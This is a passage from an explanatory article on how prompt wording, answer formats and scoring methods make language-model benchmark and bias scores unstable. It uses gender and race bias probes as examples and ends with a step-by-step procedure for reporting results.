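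Seshadri and colleagues aimed for rewordings that were similar in meaning but not necessarily equivalent. Changing the tense slightly changes the meaning, so some of the variation in the table is not strictly a failure of invariance. The variation is still a problem for anyone who treats the original template as a measure of the model's gender associations in general, because "is" is no better a choice than "was" for that purpose.

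### Naming the group

Many bias tests insert a word such as "Black", "White", "female" or "male" into a fixed sentence and check whether the model's output changes. Yang and colleagues note that these benchmarks rely on the tacit assumption that any difference comes from the demographic attribute. However, people mention some groups more often than others. They tend to write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. Linguists call a group "unmarked" if it usually goes unmentioned. In American English, writers have traditionally treated men and White people as unmarked.

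Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, argue that this distorts bias scores. Their main experiments concern race. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify text as positive, neutral or negative, then tested them on three sets of templates with six racial groups. An example in the style of one set is "A White cartoonist is a person who specialises in drawing cartoons", which is neutral whatever the group. For each group they computed

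gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over all six groups

They did this for two kinds of error, wrongly labelling a text negative and wrongly labelling it positive.

The models tended to label text about White people negative too often and positive too rarely. For each model and set of templates, Kohankhaki and colleagues found the groups with the highest and lowest gaps. The White group was one of those two in 58% of cases for false negative labels and 100% for false positive labels. If the order of the six groups were random, it would be one of the two in a third of cases. Six models that classified the text from a prompt, without the extra training, showed a similar pattern.

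Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against White people. They suggest that the models handle explicit phrases such as "White cartoonist" badly because these phrases are rare in the training text. Writers who mention that someone is White are also often discussing racism or conflict, and the word may carry some of that negativity into unrelated sentences.

If they are right, the error also affects the scores of the other groups. Suppose the odd phrasing adds 12 percentage points to the error rate for White people. The average over six groups then rises by 2 points, so the gap for every other group falls by 2 points. A real bias of 2 points against one of those groups would disappear from the results.

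This explanation is still a conjecture, as Kohankhaki and colleagues say. To test it properly, someone would have to train a model from scratch on text that mentions every group's race equally often. They also suggest a much easier check, which is to compare "a CEO" with "a White CEO". The problem may also be shrinking. The average difference in false negative labels between the highest and lowest groups was 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2 points for the newer Llama-3-8B.

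They found a similar pattern for gender in a smaller experiment, where text that explicitly described people as male got too many negative labels and too few positive ones, though fewer of these gaps were significant. The pronoun test mostly avoids this problem, because "he" is as ordinary a word as "she", but the suggested prime that states the technician's gender without a pronoun does not. "The technician, a man, told the customer the repair was finished" is odd, perhaps odder than the version with "a woman". A tester who uses this pair should compare both versions with the plain sentence as well as with each other.

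### Is the bias in the model or in the test?

Gender bias scores could be artefacts of the test, and some individual results clearly are. RoBERTa's association of good traits with women did not hold when the tense changed. In the re-analyses described earlier, most of the apparent effects of a patient's gender on medical answers were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

The scores do not seem to be only artefacts of wording, though. If they were, their direction should change about as often as their size does, but in the sentiment task 28 rewordings favoured men and one favoured women. The shift from "professor" to "nurse" for female biographies also remained after a comparison with paraphrases. In the pronoun experiment, four of the five models followed stereotypes to a significant degree without a priming sentence.

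*SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the associations are real. The study asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, whether men or women are more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as a kitchen, a garage or a beauty salon. Each model answered 30 times per place. The number of places where a model leaned significantly toward one gender ranged from 32 for a DeepSeek model to all 62 for Phi-3. Chance alone would produce about three. The patterns were also similar across models, with an average correlation above 0.6.

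The question always listed "men" before "women", so some of these leans could have come from a tendency to pick the first or the second option. That tendency could not explain why a model answers differently for the kitchen and the garage, because the order was the same for both.

Su, Lou and colleagues treat neutrality as the ideal for this task, which is debatable. "Who is more likely to be found in the beauty salon?" sounds like a factual question, and for some places the accurate answer isn't neutral. They partly address this by reporting that the models' associations were much stronger than the real-world differences. That is a better reason to call the models biased than the fact that their answers lean toward one gender.

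The evidence best supports the view that models have real gender associations, but that context greatly affects how strongly they show up and sometimes whether they show up at all. When an association appears in 28 of 40 wordings and is absent in 11 others, both counts are informative about the model, and testing a single wording can't reveal either.

If the measured bias depends on the context, there may be no context-free amount of bias for a better test to measure. Averaging over many wordings gives a stable number, but that number depends on which wordings are included, as it did with w in the opening example. Researchers would need a reason to choose one mix of contexts over another, and the most obvious reason is that people use the model in those contexts.

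### Measuring bias in realistic tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias in Language Models* for testing models on the tasks people use them for. They call many standard bias benchmarks "trick tests" because researchers designed them to bring out biased behaviour in contrived situations. One example is BBQ, in which a model may have to guess from very little information whether a girl or a boy is better at maths. Few users would ask for that, yet Google used BBQ to test PaLM 2, and Anthropic used it to test early versions of Claude and reported an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2.

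Lum and colleagues compared artificial tests with three kinds of writing that people might request: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They used the same 40 occupations throughout, half mostly female and half mostly male. In the artificial tests, they measured the model's probabilities for gendered words after phrases such as "accountant is", or for the correct person in questions about whom a pronoun refers to. In the realistic tasks, they generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation and counted the pronouns in each to classify it as about a man or a woman.

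They computed three measures for each task. "Skew" is the average lean towards men or women. "Neutrality" is the average distance from an even split, ignoring direction. "Stereotype" is how closely the genders match occupational stereotypes. In the artificial version, it is how much better the model links pronouns to people when the sentence fits the stereotype.

Among three sizes of Llama-2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests, so anyone choosing the least biased model from those tests would have picked it. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine combinations of task and measure. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of nine on average. Results were similar for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM.

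Nine overlapping comparisons between three old models make a close relationship between the two kinds of test unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one. In the final version of their paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) cautiously conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias. In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan point out more broadly that the field has no formal framework for determining when bias test results will carry over to the way people use a model.

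Realistic tasks don't remove the problem of unstable answers, however. The least biased model differed across the study's three realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories was little guide to how a model would do on user profiles. Each task also had only one prompt, and Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base its wording on a systematic review of the prompts people write. A differently worded request for a bedtime story might have changed the ranking again.

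Some of the disagreement between artificial and realistic tests could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. A researcher could check this by writing ten versions of each task and comparing how the models rank on each version. If the rankings differ as much between two requests for a bedtime story as between a story request and an artificial test, the realism of the task isn't the explanation. Realism probably is the explanation if the rankings are usually similar across story requests but different on the artificial test.

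Noise also affects the two kinds of test differently. Lum and colleagues read exact probabilities in the artificial tests but estimated them from sampled texts in the realistic tests. A perfectly balanced model that writes 30 texts per occupation would get a neutrality score of about 0.15 instead of 0, because the measure ignores direction, so chance imbalances toward men and women don't cancel out. The Llama-2 models all had the same number of texts, so sampling noise probably affected their scores more than their ranking.

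A tester could easily put the technician and the customer into a realistic task, such as summarising a service report for a manager. The report would refer to the technician as "she" or "he" and never mention the customer's gender, and the tester would word the request in several ways. The model would be free to write "they" or repeat "the customer". The tester would record how often the summaries give the customer a gender, and how that gender depends on the technician's. A forced choice between two pronouns can make a rare change look large, so these figures would reflect what a manager would read in the summaries better than a forced-choice score does.

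## What unstable answers do to benchmark scores and how to report them

Suppose two models take the same benchmark in five equivalent wordings and get these invented scores, in per cent:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| 2 | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| 3 | 66 | 73 | −7 |
| 4 | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| 5 | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| Average | 70 | 69 | 1 |

A researcher who used only wording 3 would report that B leads by 7 points, and one who used only wording 4 would report that A leads by 7. A leads by 1 point on average, but the gaps have a standard deviation of 5.5, so with five wordings the standard error of the average is about 2.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.8 to 7.8, so the scores don't show which model is better. If the true gap were 1 point and the standard deviation stayed the same, a researcher would need about 115 wordings before the interval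 excluded zero. Even then, the interval would account only for the choice of wording and not for the added error from the choice of questions.

The ranking is this uncertain partly because wordings that suit A tend not to suit B. If each wording had raised or lowered both scores equally, the gap would have been 1 point every time. Any one wording would then have given the same ranking as all five, though not the same scores.

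*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this distinction with generalizability theory, a branch of test theory about how far a score carries over to other acceptable conditions. Relative error changes the order of the things being compared, and absolute error also includes shifts that move every score together. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks by treating the models as the things to compare. A common summary is

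generalizability coefficient = true variance between models / (true variance between models + relative error variance)

For A and B, the estimated coefficient is 0 because their averages are closer together than we would expect from error alone. Adding a weak model C that scores 50 in every wording raises the coefficient to 0.99, although A and B have not changed. A benchmark can therefore look very reliable because it separates good models from bad ones, but be useless for choosing between the top two.

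### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if measuring again gives the same result, and valid if it measures what researchers claim it measures.

Whether a score is reliable depends on what changes between the measurements. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested four setups three times each at a temperature of 0.1, and the answers agreed at least 99% of the time. The answers were therefore very reliable across repeated runs, but this test doesn't show whether they would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

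A score from one wording can also lack validity, because it partly measures how well the model handles that wording. If a medical test requires a strict answer format, a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses marks, even though the test is meant to measure medical knowledge.

Reliability alone doesn't make a score valid. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in several paraphrases. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer under at least one paraphrase in 9.4% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer as with the real image 85.0% of the time, and the smaller one 66.4%. Yes-or-no answers often match by chance, but the larger model's consistency still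 seems to come partly from relying less on the X-ray.

A leaderboard for the same benchmark, last updated by SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven in August 2026, shows a more extreme case. One model changed its answer on only 0.8% of paraphrase pairs in a Vietnamese dataset, but it said yes to more than 98% of the original questions. Similarly, in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the most consistent model on clinical questions, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate, with 33.0% to 43.5% accuracy.

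Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to judge either property. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. They focused mainly on construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about an ability such as reasoning. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of it. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which accepts only answers that match the expected text.

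These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, the reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. But an error of a few points would hardly change the finding about statistical tests.

Bean and colleagues recommend including variations of the same item. They note that benchmarks often lack these because many reuse exams written for people, where there is little reason to ask the same question in several phrasings. They also recommend checking the software that extracts answers from a model's output. This check matters a great deal when measuring sensitivity to wording.

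### How much scores vary

The best-known early evidence concerns formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt the same and varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and option numbering. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats' scores was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

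Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, as with A and B. When one of two Llama-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a significance test on a single format could have supported either ranking, depending on the format.

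Newer models are still sensitive to small changes in a prompt, but how sensitive depends heavily on the change. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, while the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered its accuracy by an average of 6.5 points. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 9.3 points. Each figure is for the worst of several changes, so a typical prompt with typos would lower accuracy less. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but it only reduced the average loss under the most damaging kinds of word-level change from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

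The August 2026 leaderboard covers more recent models, tested on the 500 hardest questions from each of three X-ray datasets. The share of paraphrase pairs with different answers ranged from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5 changed its answer on 8.4% of pairs with thinking off and 9.5% with adaptive thinking. SAIL Lab chose these questions as a stress test, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions. Like all flip rates, they also include run-to-run noise.

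Some results look worse than they are because the versions aren't clearly equivalent. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave 11 models seven versions of each medical multiple-choice question:

- the original
- the correct option always in fourth place
- no option labels
- Roman numerals as labels
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
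- an open question without options

GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven versions of each question but answered all seven correctly for only 58.0% of questions. A model with the same average would score 84.4% on both measures if rewording never changed whether it was right. If its successes were independent from one version to the next, it would get all seven right for 0.844⁷, or 31%, of questions.

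Much of the gap comes from the version that removes the correct option. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on it, which limited its score for all seven versions to at most that figure, and averaged 87.8% on the other six. Recognising that every listed option is wrong is arguably a different and harder task than picking the right one. The 58.0% fairly measures how often the model answers every version correctly, but attributing the whole gap to harmless changes would overstate how often they alter the model's answer.

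Rewording most often reverses the ranking of models with similar scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether six other models' responses were harmful, with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places almost every time, while models in the middle swapped. *MemToC* (2026) tests how models respond when a tool's output conflicts with their memory. How often a model followed an incorrect tool varied by 11 to 18 points across three formulations, and no ranking of the models held in all three. The study therefore reports the direction of its effects as its stable finding.

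### Does the answer change, or only the mark?

Rewording a question can change a model's benchmark score even when its answer stays the same. For example, if the new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", software that looks for "B" marks the correct answer wrong.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the way answers are scored explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates. They first scored multiple-choice questions with a common method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without letting it write an answer. They then let the model write freely and had another language model judge whether its answer matched the correct one.

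On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the first method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low scores probably reflect failures of the scoring method. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with the first method and 0.92 with the judge. People who checked samples of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

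On mathematics problems, software rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that, in tests of ten small models, changing the evaluator shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, more than replacing one model with another did.

This is a strong objection to studies that score answers rigidly and report only accuracy. It partly applies to the study by Sclar and colleagues, whose main results come from ranking the valid options by probability. The models didn't have to write answers, so bad formatting can't explain those results, but the top-ranked option may not be the answer the model would have written.

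The evidence that rankings are stable is weaker on the harder benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average rank correlation with the judge was 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four open ones. Adding stronger commercial models made the ranking look more stable, much as adding model C did in the invented example.

Individual answers still varied after the scoring problem was gone. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, only 52% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The average can stay steady because gains and losses cancel out, as Faghih and colleagues found with paraphrased factual questions. Hua and colleagues therefore give good reason to trust a well-scored average, but less reason to trust the answer to a particular question.

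The objection also doesn't explain the pronoun results. A forced choice between "she" and "he" leaves little room for matching errors, and Kumar and colleagues discarded very few answers. Most yes-or-no tests also leave little room for such errors, as long as the model gives a clear yes or no.

Using a language model as a judge adds another prompt whose wording can affect the scores. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from two judges on ARC-Challenge, but those judges only had to compare an answer with a known correct one. Deciding whether a response is harmful leaves more room for interpretation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, rewording the judge's instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place on one task but never changed the ranking on a benchmark of open-ended dialogue. Testing the judge on the task in question is safer than assuming it is stable.

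### Averages, ranges and cheaper estimates

The simplest remedy is to average scores over many wordings, as *State of What Art?* proposed. Ten wordings require ten times as many model runs as one and cut the standard error due to wording by a factor of about three. The average describes performance only over the pool of wordings used, so researchers have to justify their choice of pool. Ten near-copies of the same sentence would give a precise average, but over too narrow a range of wordings to be of interest.

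The range of scores shows how much the choice of wording can change the result. For model A, it is 66% to 74%. But the range grows as more wordings are tried, even if the model stays the same. If A's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the expected range is about 7 points with five wordings and 16 with a hundred. Ranges are therefore comparable only between studies that tried the same number and kind of wordings. Run-to-run noise also widens the range.

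"Worst case" can mean the worst wording for the whole benchmark or the worst wording for each question. A scores 66% on its worst wording, but the share of questions it answers correctly in all five wordings could be much lower, because it may get different questions wrong in different wordings. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a score that penalizes inconsistent answers. With 26 variations of each medical exam question, the penalty was small for GPT-4o but large for the smaller medical models. Such a score makes sense where one wrong answer could do serious harm. It is hard to interpret as a general measure of knowledge because it combines accuracy and consistency in one number.

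Estimating the whole distribution of scores doesn't have to cost much more than a normal evaluation. PromptEval, a method from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tests each template on only a few questions and predicts the other results. In its simplest form, it assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how well the template works and β how hard the question is. Say there are 100 templates and 1,000 questions. A full test takes 100,000 calls, but PromptEval might use 2,000:

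1. Spread the calls evenly, so that each template gets 20 questions and each question appears with two templates.
2. Fit θ for every template and β for every question to the observed results.
3. Use the formula to predict the 98,000 missing results.
4. Combine observed and predicted results into a score for each template, then read off the median and other quantiles.

With only twenty questions per template, each template's score would have a standard error of about 10 points. The method reduces this error by accounting for how hard each template's questions were. It can also use information about the templates and questions, such as their content. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the quantiles of scores over 100 templates using as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer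 could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such experience might get.

The formula assumes that a better template helps on every question. It has no term for a template that helps with one question and hurts another, so the method is suited to estimating the spread of scores, not to finding which answers change. The method also needs a pool of templates to start from and can't show whether they are equivalent.

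### When one wording is the right one to test

An average across wordings is the wrong summary when a model will be used with only one of them. For example, a hospital's software may put every question into the same template. If that template uses wording 3, the hospital should prefer model B, which scores 73% on that wording, to model A, which scores 66%, even though A has the higher average.

The hospital should still choose the template on one set of questions and measure performance on another, because the best of several measured scores is usually partly luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that even with 200 examples, the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of the repeated evaluations. Even with a fixed template, doctors will phrase their questions differently and the patient notes will mention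 different people, so the test should vary those parts.

Using the wording that gives a model its best score is reasonable when building a product, but it makes a comparison misleading unless every model gets the same treatment. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated an unequal comparison of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. One model rose from fifth to third place when it was given its best prompts and the others kept their defaults.

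### A reporting procedure

The following steps apply to ordinary benchmarks and to tests like the one with the technician and the customer.

1. **Claim.** Decide before the test whether the result is supposed to describe a score, a ranking, the effect of one change or the behaviour of one product.
2. **Wordings.** Publish every prompt in full, and explain how you chose the wordings and who checked that they are equivalent. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. If one of these changes, report the results separately instead of averaging over them.
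3. **Contexts.** Describe the text around each item and how often each kind occurs. For the pronoun test, that includes the share of passages with a feminine prime. Give the result for each context as well as the average.
4. **Option order.** Run every order, or a random sample if there are too many, and show the results by order as well as the average.
5. **Sampling.** State the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the number of runs per prompt. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, warns that a commercial model can change while its name stays the same. For a fuller list, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) works through the 14 core items of a general checklist called GUIDE-LLM.
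6. **Scoring.** Give the share of unusable answers for each wording, and keep the full outputs so that others can score them again. If the share differs between wordings, try a second scoring method.
7. **Controls.** Rerun unchanged prompts to measure noise. To attribute a shift to one feature, such as the gender of a pronoun, add a paraphrase baseline. Include some items with a known answer where possible.
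8. **Uncertainty.** Show the score for every wording, then give an interval that allows for the choice of both questions and wordings. For several models, also report how well the rankings agree and how far the scores move, as *AlienBench* (2026) does for each pair of wordings. A ranking can hold while every score drops by 10 points.

The design limits which claims the results can support:

| Design | Claim it can support |
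|---|---|
| One wording, one run | The model got this score with this prompt on this occasion. |
| One wording, several runs | The model performs at this level with this prompt, for example in a product that uses it. |
| Many wordings, one run each | The model averages this score over the pool. The spread combines wording effects and noise. |
| Many wordings, several runs each | Wording changes the score by this much beyond noise. |
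| Two contexts that differ in one word, several runs each | Changing this word changes the answers. |
| The same two contexts plus matched paraphrases | The word has a larger effect than ordinary rewording. |
| Contexts sampled from real use | The model behaves this way in that use. |

If a researcher can run a benchmark only four times, running four wordings once each usually gives a better estimate of the average than running one wording four times, because it reduces both run-to-run noise and the error from the choice of wording. But the researcher then can't calculate how much of the variation is noise, a drawback that *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out for single-run designs in general. Running a random tenth of the questions a second time in each wording would give a rough estimate of the noise with 10% more calls.
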